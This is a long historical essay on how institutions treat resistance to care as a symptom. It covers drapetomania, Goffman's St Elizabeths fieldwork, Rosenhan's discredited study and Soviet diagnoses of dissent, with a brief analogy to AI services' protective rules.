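# How Caretaking Institutions Come to Treat Resistance as a Symptom, from Asylums to AI Services

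## What it means to read resistance as a symptom

Asylums, psychiatric wards, care homes and, more recently, online services with protective rules look after people who do not always want the care. Some resist by refusing it, complaining about it, finding a way round it or leaving, and whoever runs the institution has to decide what this resistance means. It may point to a problem with the care, such as a drug's bad side effects or a poor rule. It may also be a symptom of the condition that brought the person under care, and then the natural response is more of the same care with less choice about it. Staff are sometimes right to read resistance as a symptom. A person in the middle of a manic episode, for example, may well refuse treatment because of the mania. But when staff are wrong, the institution loses one of its few ways of finding out that it has made a mistake.

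### Drapetomania

The plainest example comes from American slavery. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a New Orleans physician, reported to the Medical Association of Louisiana on what he took to be the diseases peculiar to black people. He claimed to have discovered one of them himself, which he named drapetomania, from the Greek for a runaway slave and for madness. Its "diagnostic symptom" was running away. Cartwright wrote in *Diseases and Peculiarities of the Negro Race* that running away was in most cases a disease of the mind like any other, and easier to cure than most.

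Cartwright's argument depended on the premise that servitude was good for the enslaved. He defended it with a reading of scripture in which God had made black people "submissive knee-benders", and with a theory of physiology. According to the historian John S. Haller's *The Negro and the Southern Physician*, Cartwright believed that black people's blood took up too little oxygen, that idleness made this worse, and that labour under a white master sent red blood to the brain and improved the mind. David Pilgrim's *Drapetomania* (Jim Crow Museum, 2005) says this presented slavery as a "therapeutic necessity". On that premise, a runaway was fleeing treatment, which no healthy person would do. People kept risking their lives to escape, which was obvious evidence that servitude was not good for them, but Cartwright had already dismissed that evidence by classifying escape as a symptom of illness.

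Cartwright's remedies began with kindness. He told masters to provide food, clothing, fuel and a separate house for each family, and warned that masters who treated enslaved people cruelly or as equals lost them. When someone grew "sulky and dissatisfied", the master should look for the cause and remove it. Discontent therefore counted as information about the master until the master, who judged whether a cause existed, found none. For those who were discontented "without cause", Cartwright reported that experience favoured whipping. For anyone who still claimed equality with the master, he recommended punishment until they submitted, for "their own good".

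Cartwright treated poor work as a symptom, just as he had running away. He attributed careless work, broken tools and trouble with overseers to another new disease, dysaesthesia aethiopica. Overseers called this behaviour "rascality" and thought it deliberate, but Cartwright said it came from the disease. He also rejected the explanation that slavery itself produced the behaviour, claiming that nearly all free black people without a white person to direct them had the disease.

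Cartwright had standing as a physician, but how seriously people took his diagnosis is a separate question. A medical-journal notice of 1852, *Dr. Samuel A. Cartwright*, ranked him among the South's most eminent physicians, and the historian Katherine Bankole-Medina, in BackStory's *The Psychology of Escape*, calls him a "rock star" there. Christopher Willoughby, a historian of medicine, writes in *Slavery and Disability Discourse* that Cartwright caught the attention of many white southerners. In an earlier conference abstract, *Running away from Drapetomania*, Willoughby argued against dismissing him as a quack, because he drew on the pathological anatomy and medical statistics that were then new.

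Few physicians adopted Cartwright's diagnosis, according to the psychiatrist George Dawson, who summarises Willoughby's later research on his blog Real Psychiatry (2021). Dawson also quotes the historian Wendy Gonaver on its "conspicuous absence" from the Eastern Lunatic Asylum in Williamsburg, Virginia, the only asylum that had enslaved patients. Gonaver worked from the asylum's own archives, according to a review of her book, *Race, Medicine, and the Origins of American Psychiatry*. Dawson is not neutral, because he wants to clear psychiatry of any connection with Cartwright, but doctors in Williamsburg should have had the most use for the diagnosis.

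Southern medical journals printed both approval and criticism of Cartwright's wider report, and Haller finds that most of the articles objected to his evidence. An anonymous reviewer in Charleston wrote that planters had imported Africans for money and that science "blushes" at being used to support such an argument. The journal's editor agreed that the review demolished Cartwright, but still defended slavery. In the North, *Dr. Cartwright on “Drapetomania”* (1854), an editorial in the Buffalo Medical Journal, openly mocked him by inventing a related disease that made schoolboys run off to the orchards and was also traditionally cured by whipping. It added that Cartwright had failed to notice that drapetomania patients who reached the far shore of the Great Lakes danced for a moment and then appeared well.

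Drapetomania is therefore better evidence about a form of reasoning than about nineteenth-century medical practice. Plantations also existed for profit and only borrowed the language of care, so they were not caretaking institutions. The later cases are harder because most of the institutions did exist to help, and many of the people in them were ill.

### Total institutions, and services that only resemble them

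Many of these institutions fit a description that the sociologist Erving Goffman gave in *Asylums* (1961), after fieldwork in a mental hospital. A total institution, in his sense, is a place where a large number of people in the same situation live and work, cut off from wider society for an appreciable time, under one formally administered routine. Goffman starts from the ordinary arrangement, in which people sleep, play and work in different places, with different companions and under different authorities. A total institution breaks this down in four ways:

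- All of life goes on in one place under one authority.
- Each part of the day passes in the company of a large batch of others, whom the staff treat alike and require to do the same things together.
- Officials schedule the day tightly from above, through explicit rules.
- The activities belong to a single plan that is supposed to serve the institution's official aims.

Each feature of a total institution can also be found elsewhere. A farm family, for example, may live and work inside one fence, but nobody moves its members through the day as a group. Goffman's term describes a place where a small staff has power over a large managed group and a barrier, such as a locked door or a stretch of water, hinders leaving. His examples include homes for the aged, prisons, ships and monasteries, so the term does not indicate whether the inmates are ill or the staff unkind.

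St Elizabeths Hospital in Washington fits this description, as do the old English asylums and the psychiatric hospitals that held dissenters in the Soviet Union and black patients in Michigan. A locked ward today fits it during a patient's stay, although stays are often short. The open wards of Trieste are an attempt to move away from this kind of institution. Legal campaigns over the right to refuse treatment mostly concern people inside such places or at risk of entering them.

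AI services only resemble asylums. Their users sleep, work and see their friends elsewhere, and can usually close the account and go to a competitor, though some people come to depend on one particular model, and a law may impose the same age check on every service. Even so, a company that misreads a complaint does far less to the person than a hospital that misreads a refusal and keeps the door locked. The similarity is that the organisation that writes a protective rule may also decide what an objection to it means. Goffman used the term "secondary adjustments" for the unauthorised ways inmates get round what an institution expects of them, and a user who rewords a message to slip past a filter is doing something similar. Even when nobody is confined, such a workaround raises the question of whether the problem is in the user or in the filter.

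### When refusal is evidence

A refusal is evidence of a disorder only if people with the disorder refuse more often than people without it, so showing that many people with the disorder refuse is not enough.

Suppose that 30 people in a group of 100 have a disorder, and that 60% of those 30 refuse the treatment on offer, as do 50% of the other 70.

| | Refuse | Accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
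| Disordered | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Not disordered | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Total | 53 | 47 | 100 |

Of the 53 people who refuse, 18 have the disorder (about 34%), compared with 12 of the 47 who accept (about 26%). The rate for the whole group is 30%, so a refusal raises the probability of the disorder by about four points, and roughly two out of three refusers do not have it. A psychiatrist who says that refusal is "consistent with" the disorder is right, but refusal is only weak evidence for it.

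With different rates, refusal can be strong evidence of disorder. If 90% of people with a disorder refuse and only 10% of the others do, a refusal raises the probability of disorder from 30% to about 79%, and it would be foolish to ignore it. This may be true of some disorders in some settings. But the refusal rate among people without the disorder depends on the institution. If worse food or a harsher drug makes them refuse as often as people with the disorder, refusal carries no information about who has it. Bad care therefore weakens the inference in the places where staff see the most refusals and are most tempted to draw it.

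Frederick Law Olmsted, a journalist, compared runaway slaves with runaway white convicts, which Cartwright never did. In an 1856 travel book, reproduced by the online archive Documenting the American South, Olmsted noted with heavy irony that colonial newspapers were full of advertisements for runaway white convicts, among them English, Irish, Welsh and Scots. He concluded that drapetomania, Cartwright's supposed disease that made slaves run away, must once have been more common among whites. If people of any origin run from bondage, a doctor should be able to see their running as evidence about the bondage.

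The rates can go wrong in a second way. The obvious way to estimate how often disordered people refuse is to count refusals among those who already have the diagnosis. If their refusals contributed to the diagnosis, the count will be high whatever the true rate is.

The self-confirming reading goes further than a badly estimated rate. Under it both answers count as evidence that the person needs the care: refusal shows the illness, and acceptance shows that the person has begun to recognise it. No set of rates can produce this. Write D for the disorder, R for refusal and A for acceptance. Then

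P(D) = P(D given R) × P(R) + P(D given A) × P(A).

The starting probability is an average of the two later ones, weighted by how likely each answer is. In the example, 53% of 34 plus 47% of 26 is 30, apart from rounding. An average cannot be lower than both of the numbers being averaged, so if refusal raises the probability, acceptance must lower it. An interpreter who expects to be more confident after either answer should have been more confident before asking, and then the answer makes no difference to that confidence.

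*Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky named after this rule, illustrates it with the witch trials described in 1631 by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. In these trials, a bad life counted as proof of a woman's guilt, but so did a good one, because witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. Once she was in prison, both fear and calm counted as proof.

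The rule allows both answers to be compatible with a disorder, and the probability of disorder can stay high after either. Several kinds of refusal can each raise it, provided that some other response would lower it. An interpreter may also take neither answer at face value and look for other evidence, which is roughly how Sigmund Freud defended psychoanalysis. In *Constructions in Analysis*, Freud (1937) responded to the charge that analysts play "Heads I win, tails you lose", since they count a patient's agreement as confirmation and disagreement as mere resistance. He thought the charge unjust because analysts give a plain yes no more authority than a plain no and wait for other signs, such as new memories. The defence is logically sound, but it leaves the question of whether any of those signs could have counted against the analyst's interpretation.

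### Caused, unwise, inconvenient

Suppose a patient on a ward stops taking a medicine. A nurse might say the disorder caused the refusal, because the patient's psychosis includes a belief that the tablets are poison. Psychiatrists say such a patient lacks insight, the recognition that one is ill and needs treatment. The nurse might instead say the refusal is unwise, because a relapse would be worse than the weight gain the patient wants to avoid. Or the refusal might just be inconvenient, since somebody now has to argue, fill in a form and watch for trouble.

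The claims that a refusal is caused by illness, that it is unwise, and that it is inconvenient are independent of one another. A deluded patient can refuse a drug that would do harm, and healthy people often make unwise medical choices. Inconvenience describes only the refusal's effect on the ward. The claims also need different evidence. To show that illness caused a refusal, one has to know something about how this person came to refuse. Showing that it was unwise requires weighing outcomes, and how much each outcome matters is partly for the patient to decide.

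In practice they blend into each other, as Olmsted's pages on runaways show. He begins with the "great inconvenience and loss" to those who employed slaves. He then observes that people ran even when they were well fed and not overworked, though they faced hardship ahead and severe punishment if caught. By a planter's reckoning, this made flight unwise. Planters attributed it to depravity, and Cartwright attributed it to disease. Olmsted suspected that it was the natural instinct of freedom, which would mean the planters had left something out of their reckoning.

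When anyone interprets resistance, in an asylum or in a chatbot company, it matters who is interpreting it and what that person stands to lose. Cartwright, who took defiance for a symptom, owned slaves himself. An interpreter with a stake in the answer can still be right, but it then matters more what could prove the interpreter wrong. One of Olmsted's informants told him about an overseer who took a man's complaint of illness for sulkiness, beat him and sent him to work. Two days later the man was dead. After that, the overseer let people rest when they said they were sick, without examining them closely. He had made the opposite mistake to Cartwright's by taking a symptom for defiance, and an institution that resolved never to see symptoms in resistance would repeat it.

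Reading resistance as a symptom does little harm if it is wrong and leads only to a conversation or a second opinion. It needs much better evidence when it leads to a forced injection or to the loss of a service someone relies on. The institution's response may also provoke fresh resistance, which staff then record as another symptom. Goffman called this process looping.

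## St Elizabeths Hospital and Goffman's study of inmates

Much of Goffman's evidence for looping came from St Elizabeths, a federal psychiatric hospital in Washington with just over 7,000 patients. He spent a year there in 1955 and 1956 as an assistant to the athletic director, while attached to the National Institute of Mental Health. When pressed, he said he was a student of recreation and community life. He spent his days with the patients, avoided socialising with the staff, carried no key and slept elsewhere. The hospital's top management knew his purpose and could criticise his drafts but not censor them. Goffman recalls in his preface that the institute, which paid him, asked him only to soften one or two adjectives.

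Goffman collected no statistics, because he thought the time they took would keep him from learning how patients lived. He warned readers that he was biased. He thought that describing the patients' situation faithfully meant taking their side, and he excused this by pointing out that nearly all the existing literature took the psychiatrists' side. He had arrived without much respect for psychiatry. He also suspected that, as a middle-class man, he had suffered on the patients' behalf over conditions that poorer patients did not much mind.

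### How looping works

Outside an institution, someone given a humiliating order can obey it while scowling, muttering, being sarcastic or leaving out "sir" to show that they think the order is beneath them. In a total institution, Goffman observed, staff can punish these displays too, citing sullenness or insolence as grounds. In his example of this simplest form of looping, taken from a convent memoir, a nun who had to drink soup begged from the other sisters' bowls hid her feelings of revolt because she knew that a rebellious look would earn her the same penance again.

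In a mental hospital, staff can also treat the scowl as a medical finding. The sequence below combines separate passages of *Asylums*, some based on other hospitals, and is not one patient's history.

1. An able-bodied adult has to ask a nurse for clean bedding or a match. The nurse promises to see to it in a moment and walks away.
2. The patient complains to the psychiatrist, who is under pressure to treat such "outpourings" as signs of the illness and to discount what they say about the hospital.
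3. Staff put the episode into technical language. An action that seemed aggressive to the official on the receiving end becomes "aggressivity", a trait of the patient, and the official's part in it drops out.
4. Staff send the patient to a worse ward as a punishment, and describe this as a transfer to a ward "whose arrangements he can cope with".

The worse ward has more indignities, so the sequence can start again. Even the threat of a move may be enough to restart it. Goffman quotes the memoir of a former patient who lived on an open ward, where the smallest offence, such as a nervous symptom or a slight to a nurse, led to talk of a move to a closed ward. The patient became so obsessed with being sent back for not eating that they were repelled even by food they could otherwise have swallowed. A nurse who saw only the untouched plate would have had good reason to record an eating problem.

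Looping has a second form, which depends on an inmate's whole life going on in one place. Most people can be bitter at home and pleasant at work without people in one place hearing how they act in the other. In Goffman's account, a patient who tries to appear calm and sensible at a treatment conference may find that staff have brought reports of apathy at recreation, or a bitter letter to a brother, who passed it to the hospital for the file.

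This can happen without cruel doctors. In *Asylums*, Goffman compares psychiatrists to repairers. The owner of a broken object says what is wrong with it, and the repairer listens and also inspects the object. Ordinary medicine works in much the same way, with the patient as both the owner and the object. But patients held against their will often have more to report about the hospital than about themselves. A psychiatrist who pursues those reports is no longer doing the job he trained for and is taking sides against his employer. It is easier for him to treat what the patient says as a symptom he has observed than as an owner's report of what is wrong.

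Goffman's clearest case is a group-therapy session he watched. A black patient complained about race relations in the partly segregated hospital. The therapist told him to ask himself why he, out of all the black patients present, had chosen this moment to express the feeling, and what that could mean about him as a person. Goffman calls the example relatively extreme. It is useful because anyone could have checked the complaint. The therapist may have been right that the man had a personal reason for speaking up then, but this had no bearing on whether the wards were segregated.

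### The ward and the file

Wards gave staff a way to reward and punish. Goffman thought psychiatrists had to be somewhat blind not to see the ward system as a means of disciplining unruly people. But the hospital also sorted patients medically, into acute, chronic and convalescent services, and staff spoke of privileges such as attending socials as if they were doses of a drug. Losing privileges for bad behaviour could therefore also make a patient look sicker.

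Staff used the case file to interpret the patient's past in the same way. They described a disease slowly taking over and treated apparently normal conduct as hiding the sickness underneath. They could disregard whatever still worked in the patient's life, except where it led the patient to accept treatment.

On the ward and in the file, staff could interpret almost anything a patient did as confirming the diagnosis. Patients who claimed to be sane were commonly told, "If you aren't sick, you wouldn't be in the hospital." Staff took a refusal of discharge as proof that the patient was too ill to leave, though Goffman points out that patients might have had sensible reasons to stay, such as the stigma outside and a comfortable position on the ward. If someone suddenly got worse, a psychiatrist might explain that the patient now felt secure enough to express the psychosis. Staff called a sudden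 improvement a "spontaneous remission", and hardly anyone considered that the patient might not have been sick in the first place.

Some individual readings of patients' behaviour may still have been correct. The sociologist David Mechanic sent his trainees to a state hospital in Wisconsin from 1961, and they often came back convinced that many patients were not ill. In *Medical Sociology*, Mechanic (1989) reports that trainees who stayed longer usually learned that a patient who seemed normal one day could be highly disturbed on another. Staff can therefore sometimes be right to judge that a patient's calm is misleading, but they need a record of the disturbed days to support that judgement and a limit on how many calm days they will explain away.

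Goffman accepted that drug doses and side effects called for medical judgement, and he thought the presence of doctors had restrained the attendants somewhat. He objected to the use of medical language to cover decisions made for other reasons. For example, drugging a ward at night allowed the hospital to employ fewer night staff, and the staff called it sedative treatment.

### Secondary adjustments

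Besides protesting or submitting, patients got by through secondary adjustments. In Goffman's account, these worked around the hospital's assumptions about what a patient should do and get, and "hence what he should be". The assumption about what he should be matters most. A patient who runs a small trade in sweets and cigarettes earns some money, and also gets to be a trader for a while instead of a case.

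Goffman called these practices together the underlife of the institution. Some of it took place in what he called free places, corners of the grounds where staff had less authority than usual and patients went to get away from the wards. He found people much more relaxed there than on some wards, where they were uneasy. If he was right, staff who saw patients only on the ward saw an unrepresentative sample of their behaviour.

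Goffman also suspected that some apparent symptoms were adjustments of this kind. New patients might seem "out of contact" or "manic" in order to avoid conversations in which they would have to accept what they had become in other people's eyes. In an earlier book, he reported that sympathetic patients sometimes put on bizarre symptoms so that student nurses would not be disappointed. This is plausible for some patients, but Goffman was inclined to see strategy, much as the staff were inclined to see illness. He had no measurements and did not sleep on the wards, so it is hard to see how he could tell a strategic withdrawal from a psychotic one.

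### What the patients' own papers record

Gambino (2013), in *Erving Goffman's Asylums and Institutional Culture in the Mid-twentieth-century United States*, examined the hospital's archives and found much that *Asylums* plays down. Patients started two newspapers in the 1940s. One, the *Elizabethan*, called itself "a paper by and for the patients". Contributors complained about losing the vote and about the rule against reading their own medical records, and patients confined to their wards joked that psychiatrists were prejudiced against sunshine.

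Patients also governed themselves to a limited extent. When officials started weekly meetings in Howard Hall, the forensic division, the patients elected officers and adopted parliamentary procedure. By 1956 an administrator counted a dozen such groups around the hospital. Within a year of Goffman's departure, patients had formed a federation representing every ward, and by 1958 many took their requests for privileges to a board of other patients, which made recommendations to the medical staff. An internal survey that year found 28 therapy groups. One participant wrote about discovering that other patients shared the same depression and despair.

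Goffman knew about these things and had an explanation for each. He saw the newspapers as "house organs" and group therapy as a method of indoctrination, in which patients well versed in the psychiatric line helped the therapist turn a complaint back on the person who made it. In his account, self-government let patients voice complaints, and in return they were supposed to give up some of their loyalty to one another and accept the staff's idea of what they should be. Gambino objects that Goffman interpreted any negotiation or search for common purpose as collusion.

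A serious problem with Goffman's book about self-confirming readings is that it offers one itself. If protest shows that a hospital crushes its patients, and cooperation shows that it has already crushed them, then nothing a patient does can count in the hospital's favour. Goffman had noticed that staff could explain any behaviour by the illness, but he could do the same with the institution.

Goffman's suspicion about the councils can be tested. If they existed only to extend the staff's control, they should have won little that patients wanted for themselves. In the 1960s the organised patients of the forensic division successfully lobbied for a parole ward, more permissive visiting rules and a circulating library, and helped create a legal assistance project for the whole hospital. These gains count against Goffman's suspicion, but less heavily because, according to Gambino, the hospital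 was already becoming more liberal and might have granted some of them anyway.

Gambino acknowledges that his evidence is limited, since the patients who felt as Goffman described were the least likely to write for a newspaper or join a dance class. The reforms also helped recently admitted patients more than those who had been there for years. St Elizabeths had historically spent more per patient than almost any other hospital in the country. Goffman himself had watched patients from good wards publicly act out the bad conditions of mental hospitals in the past, when equally bad conditions existed a few buildings away, so his account and Gambino's may largely describe different wards.

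Gambino also complains that patients never speak directly in *Asylums*, and doubts whether Goffman interviewed them systematically. Goffman says he knew more than a hundred of them. But Mechanic, drawing on survey work by Linn and by Weinstein, reports that studies that questioned patients consistently failed to reproduce Goffman's view of their experience. Many patients said the hospital had helped them or given them refuge from impossible problems. Some from poor backgrounds found it less coercive than their ordinary lives, which supports Goffman's worry about his own middle-class reactions. Linn asked 185 patients, most within 48 hours of admission, whether friends or family had betrayed them by bringing them to the hospital, as Goffman's account would predict, and three-quarters said no.

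A new patient answering questions in a locked building may have reasons to be agreeable, but Linn did not think this could explain so large a gap. The timing seems a bigger limitation, at least for looping, because somebody who has been in hospital for two days has hardly had time to complain, be written up and change wards. Mechanic thinks that surveys and observation may capture different levels of meaning, and does not choose between them.

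### The missing illness

The psychiatrist Humphry Osmond and his colleague Miriam Siegler made a more basic objection in *Goffman's Model of Mental Illness* (Siegler and Osmond, 1971). They argued that Goffman had imagined something worse than a concentration camp, because his inmates live in "a frightful exile for no reason". Goffman did give a reason. He wrote that if the hospitals in a region closed today, relatives, police and judges would clamour for new ones tomorrow. But Siegler and Osmond have a point, because he said little in *Asylums* about what had happened in those families to make them clamour. He even wrote that mental patients suffer "not from mental illness, but from contingencies", meaning roughly the accidents of who complained about them and who was available to take them in. If an account leaves out the illness, every refusal of treatment is bound to look like a reasonable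 reaction to the hospital.

*Asylums revisited* reports on a return to St Elizabeths about twenty years after Goffman's study. The researchers found both the institutionalised patients and the secondary adjustments he had described, but doubted that the one necessarily led to the other. They also questioned whether institutionalisation was always bad, and suggested that it might be the best approach available for some people. That suggestion is uncomfortable to read next to Goffman's remark that he knew of no patient who preferred a locked ward, "except patients described by staff". Still, their findings partly confirm his account, even though they did not share his politics on the matter.

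Goffman's emphasis changed in "The Insanity of Place", a 1969 essay about families living with a manic relative. His wife, Angelica Schuyler Goffman, had killed herself in 1964 after a long mental illness. Shalin (2010), in *Erving Goffman as a Pioneer in Self-Ethnography*, compares details in the essay with what friends and colleagues remembered of the Goffman household, and concludes that the essay is a disguised account of that household. Goffman no longer puts ironic quotation marks around "mental illness", and he allows that some psychoses are mainly organic. He also describes the patient and the doctor colluding against the family, whereas in *Asylums* the relatives and doctors collude against the patient.

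Goffman never said publicly that the essay was about his own life. Mechanic passes on a report that Goffman later said *Asylums* would have been a very different book had he written it after such an experience, but this is hearsay. The essay itself is about homes, and in it Goffman does not withdraw what he had written about ward transfers or case files. He does drop his tendency to treat the illness as a label that other people had found convenient.

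### Rosenhan's pseudopatients

For decades the most famous evidence that staff record normal behaviour as pathology was the psychologist David Rosenhan's experiment, published as *On being sane in insane places* (1973). Rosenhan reported that he and seven other healthy people had gone to twelve hospitals complaining of voices that said "empty", "hollow" and "thud". Every hospital admitted them, nearly always with a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Rosenhan wrote that they then behaved normally and stayed for an average of 19 days. They took notes openly, and a nurse recorded of one of them that the patient "engages in writing behavior". When patients waited outside the cafeteria half an hour before lunch, a psychiatrist told some young doctors that this showed the oral character of their illness, whereas Rosenhan thought the patients had little else to look forward to.

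The admissions in Rosenhan's paper proved little, because a doctor has good reason to take seriously a patient who reports hearing voices. The paper was so useful to Goffman's readers because of the notes about ordinary behaviour, and readers had to trust Rosenhan to report those notes honestly.

The journalist Susannah Cahalan searched for the pseudopatients for her book *The Great Pretender* (2019). She obtained the record of Rosenhan's own admission, which did not match the paper. Besides saying that he heard a few odd words, he had told the doctor, among other things, that he had thought of suicide and had put copper pots over his ears to keep out the noise. She found one of the other seven pseudopatients but not the remaining six, and came to suspect that Rosenhan had invented them. She also found Harry Lando, a ninth volunteer who had rather liked his hospital and whom Rosenhan had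 left out of the results. In *Rosenhan revisited* (2023), the sociologist Andrew Scull reviewed the evidence and called the study a successful scientific fraud.

Some of the anecdotes may be true, and the one about the cafeteria sounds like things Goffman heard. But nobody can now tell which are true, so the paper cannot support any claim about how staff chart normal behaviour.

### What survives

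Goffman's observations show that staff at St Elizabeths sometimes treated complaints as symptoms in the 1950s, but not how often, since he did not count. Nor do they support his stronger suggestion that the wards caused most of the craziness he saw there. Looping can happen even if that suggestion is wrong. A man can have schizophrenia and also be right that the nurse never brought the sheets. If staff treat his anger about the sheets as part of the schizophrenia, they will misjudge both the anger and the illness.

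Goffman distrusted the patients' councils, but they gave patients a way to complain without putting any one patient's sanity in question. When a council asks for a library or longer visiting hours, the staff can grant or refuse the request on its merits. The man who complained in group therapy about segregation raised something just as easy to check, but he raised it alone, to someone whose job was to interpret what he said.

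## Dissent diagnosed as schizophrenia in the Soviet Union and Michigan

The therapist at St Elizabeths who turned a man's complaint about segregation back on him was improvising, but Soviet psychiatrists had written guidance on people who complained. A 1970 instruction on recognising schizophrenia described patients who pursued a "just" cause, wrote endless complaints, pedantically filed their correspondence and kept detailed diaries. The historian Anastassiya Schacht quotes the instruction in *„Was uns Schizophrenie heisst …“* (2023) and points out that the Soviet opposition relied on peaceful protest, such as letters of complaint.

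In the same period, a state hospital in Michigan came to hold many black men from Detroit diagnosed with paranoid schizophrenia. Soviet psychiatrists worked under pressure from the police and the Communist Party, but nobody seems to have given the Michigan doctors orders. That makes it harder to say what went wrong there, or how many of the diagnoses were mistaken.

### Schizophrenia without psychosis

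Doctors usually diagnose schizophrenia from a psychosis, in which a person has hallucinations or delusions. Andrei Snezhnevsky, who dominated Soviet psychiatry for almost forty years, taught that the illness was much more common than people had thought, because it could begin with mild symptoms and progress only later. Patients with the form he called sluggish schizophrenia could live almost normally. In *Psychiatry as a Tool of Repression Against Dissidents in the USSR*, Robert van Voren (2011) lists "reform delusions", "struggle for the truth" and "perseverance" among its possible symptoms. Van Voren has campaigned against the political abuse of psychiatry for decades, so he is not a neutral witness, but the guidance that Schacht found is much the same.

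Snezhnevsky based the diagnosis on established psychiatric ideas. The Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler had described a latent schizophrenia. Schacht sees this mainly as a retrospective concept, which let a doctor recognise a patient's earlier oddities as the start of the illness once the patient had become psychotic. The Soviet psychiatrist Grunia Sukhareva had used "sluggish" for one course that schizophrenia could take, as opposed to an acute or episodic one. Snezhnevsky turned this course into a separate form of the illness, which could lead to psychosis or stay mild permanently. Doctors could therefore diagnose it without a psychosis, and were not proved wrong if the patient never became psychotic.

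Anatoly Smulevich, one of the main researchers on sluggish schizophrenia, told an American delegation in 1989 that 38.1% of all people with schizophrenia had this form. He counted anti-Soviet thinking among the symptoms. Van Voren recounts in *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* (2021) that Smulevich said one alleged victim had fought for freedom, and even written books about it, while neglecting everything else in his life.

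Schacht thinks it unlikely that Snezhnevsky designed the diagnosis to lock up healthy people, since psychiatrists elsewhere had fairly similar models. A 1973 World Health Organization study fits her view. In it, a computer program reassigned Moscow's schizophrenia cases to non-psychotic categories far more often than those of any other country. This suggests that Moscow doctors used the label loosely in general, though a loose label is still useful to police who want someone locked up.

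Soviet officials also made the label look more widely accepted abroad than it was. The WHO's international classification of diseases had a code for latent schizophrenia, with warnings that nobody had managed to write a generally acceptable description of the condition and that doctors should not use the code routinely. Schacht compared the WHO's English and Russian versions with the Soviet health ministry's 1983 edition and found that the ministry had removed the warnings, along with a remark that patients with the diagnosis had never shown definite signs of schizophrenia. The ministry had also added several kinds of sluggish schizophrenia under the same code.

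### From Tashkent to Chernyakhovsk

Some early cases did not rely on a psychiatric theory. The Soviet authorities held Konstantin Päts, the former president of Estonia, in a psychiatric hospital in Kazan from 1941. According to van Voren, one symptom of his illness was his constant claim to be the president of Estonia.

The case of Pyotr Grigorenko, a general who became a dissident, shows how the mature system worked. After his arrest in Tashkent in 1969, a local professor of psychiatry, Detengov, examined him and declared him sane. The authorities then hurriedly flew him to Moscow, where doctors at the Serbsky Institute, the country's leading centre for forensic psychiatry, declared him mentally ill. He spent 1970 to 1973 in the Special Psychiatric Hospital at Chernyakhovsk, one of the hospitals for people the state considered especially dangerous. He left psychiatric custody in 1974.

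Detengov's finding was good evidence, but it did not help Grigorenko, because Soviet psychiatric institutions had an informal ranking and a diagnosis from a higher one bound those below it. A local clinic doctor who changed a diagnosis was in effect attacking the institution that made it. Disagreeing from outside the hierarchy was more dangerous. According to Euromaidan Press, the psychiatrist Semyon Gluzman received a ten-year sentence for diagnosing Grigorenko as sane.

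Walter von Baeyer, a West German psychiatrist, assessed Grigorenko's reasoning rather than the man himself. He argued that Grigorenko's ideas about reform were not absurd, bizarre or egocentric, as paranoid schizophrenic delusions would be expected to be (Kosenko and Steger, 2023, *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s*). This is a fair test because a reformer whose ideas were delusional could fail it. A nurse might also have applied it. In 2006 van Voren met a nurse who had been on duty at Chernyakhovsk. She praised Grigorenko's intellect, manners and concern for his family, but had apparently never asked herself why such a man was there.

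How long patients stayed may be the best evidence that the state directed their treatment. Anatoly Koryagin, a dissident psychiatrist, examined seventeen people who had been through these hospitals or were at risk of it. He found that those charged with slandering the Soviet state usually stayed about three years, the maximum sentence for that offence, while those charged with anti-Soviet agitation, a more serious crime, stayed seven years or more. The sample was small, and people came to Koryagin because they wanted to contest a diagnosis. Still, if doctors were discharging patients when they recovered, it is hard to see why those facing more serious charges should have stayed longer.

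### Whether the psychiatrists believed it

Some psychiatrists clearly knew what they were doing. Yakov Landau of the Serbsky Institute told Polish television in 2001 that the KGB had expected certain things of the doctors there, "and we knew what they expected". Van Voren thinks the leaders of Snezhnevsky's school were cynical in this way. But in *Ending political abuse of psychiatry* (van Voren, 2016), he writes that most Soviet psychiatrists had no contact with foreign colleagues and sincerely believed that opponents of the regime were ill.

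The experience of Ada Korotenko, a Ukrainian psychiatrist, supports him. In the 1990s she examined sixty former victims for a study of the abuse, and found the names of friends under some of the original diagnoses. She realised she could have written those diagnoses herself.

In 1974 the British psychiatrist John Wing asked a question that helps to explain how a sincere doctor might have made such a diagnosis. Wing would not have diagnosed people with schizophrenia for devising alternatives to Marxism. But he wondered whether, from the Soviet doctors' point of view, someone with a slowly developing schizophrenia was responsible for an action likely to put him in a labour camp for at least three years. To a doctor who had kept quiet, giving up a career and a family for an unpopular idea could well look irrational. The more harshly the state punished dissent, the more irrational it would look,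 and the state's psychiatrists then took people's willingness to risk that punishment as a symptom.

Snezhnevsky's own role is harder to judge. Two psychiatrists from his research centre, in an unpublished analysis from the 1990s, described him as a talented scientist who submitted to the party so that he could go on working. They did not think he was the architect of the abuse. But he did take part in examining dissidents. Leonid Plyushch, a Ukrainian mathematician, recalled asking him for an assessment that would include a psychiatrist whom Plyushch or his wife trusted. When Snezhnevsky asked why he had no confidence in the doctors present, since he did not know them, Plyushch answered that he knew them from the underground press.

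### The numbers and the World Psychiatric Association

Nobody knows how many people the Soviet authorities hospitalised for political reasons. Campaigners abroad had detailed records of more than a thousand, and van Voren concludes that there were thousands. He does not include a larger group whom the authorities held briefly after a complaint or a quarrel with local officials. The journalist Kristina Safonova (2024), in *‘Compulsory medical measures’ How punitive psychiatry returned to Russia in wartime*, cites a historian's estimate that in the 1970s courts sent one in six defendants on the two main political charges for compulsory treatment. The Moscow Times' *49 Russians Targeted in Soviet-Style Punitive Psychiatry* (2024) reports that a quarter of accused dissidents were declared ill. The KGB told East German colleagues in 1976 that half of the people it had arrested for political crimes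 a few years earlier were mentally ill.

Riddle Russia's *Punitive psychiatry in Russia* repeats a far higher figure of about two million victims, from the International Society for Human Rights. That cannot be a count of prosecuted dissidents, because the KGB's chairman reported that 1,583 people were sentenced on those two charges from 1967 to 1975. The figure could make sense only under a very broad definition of political abuse.

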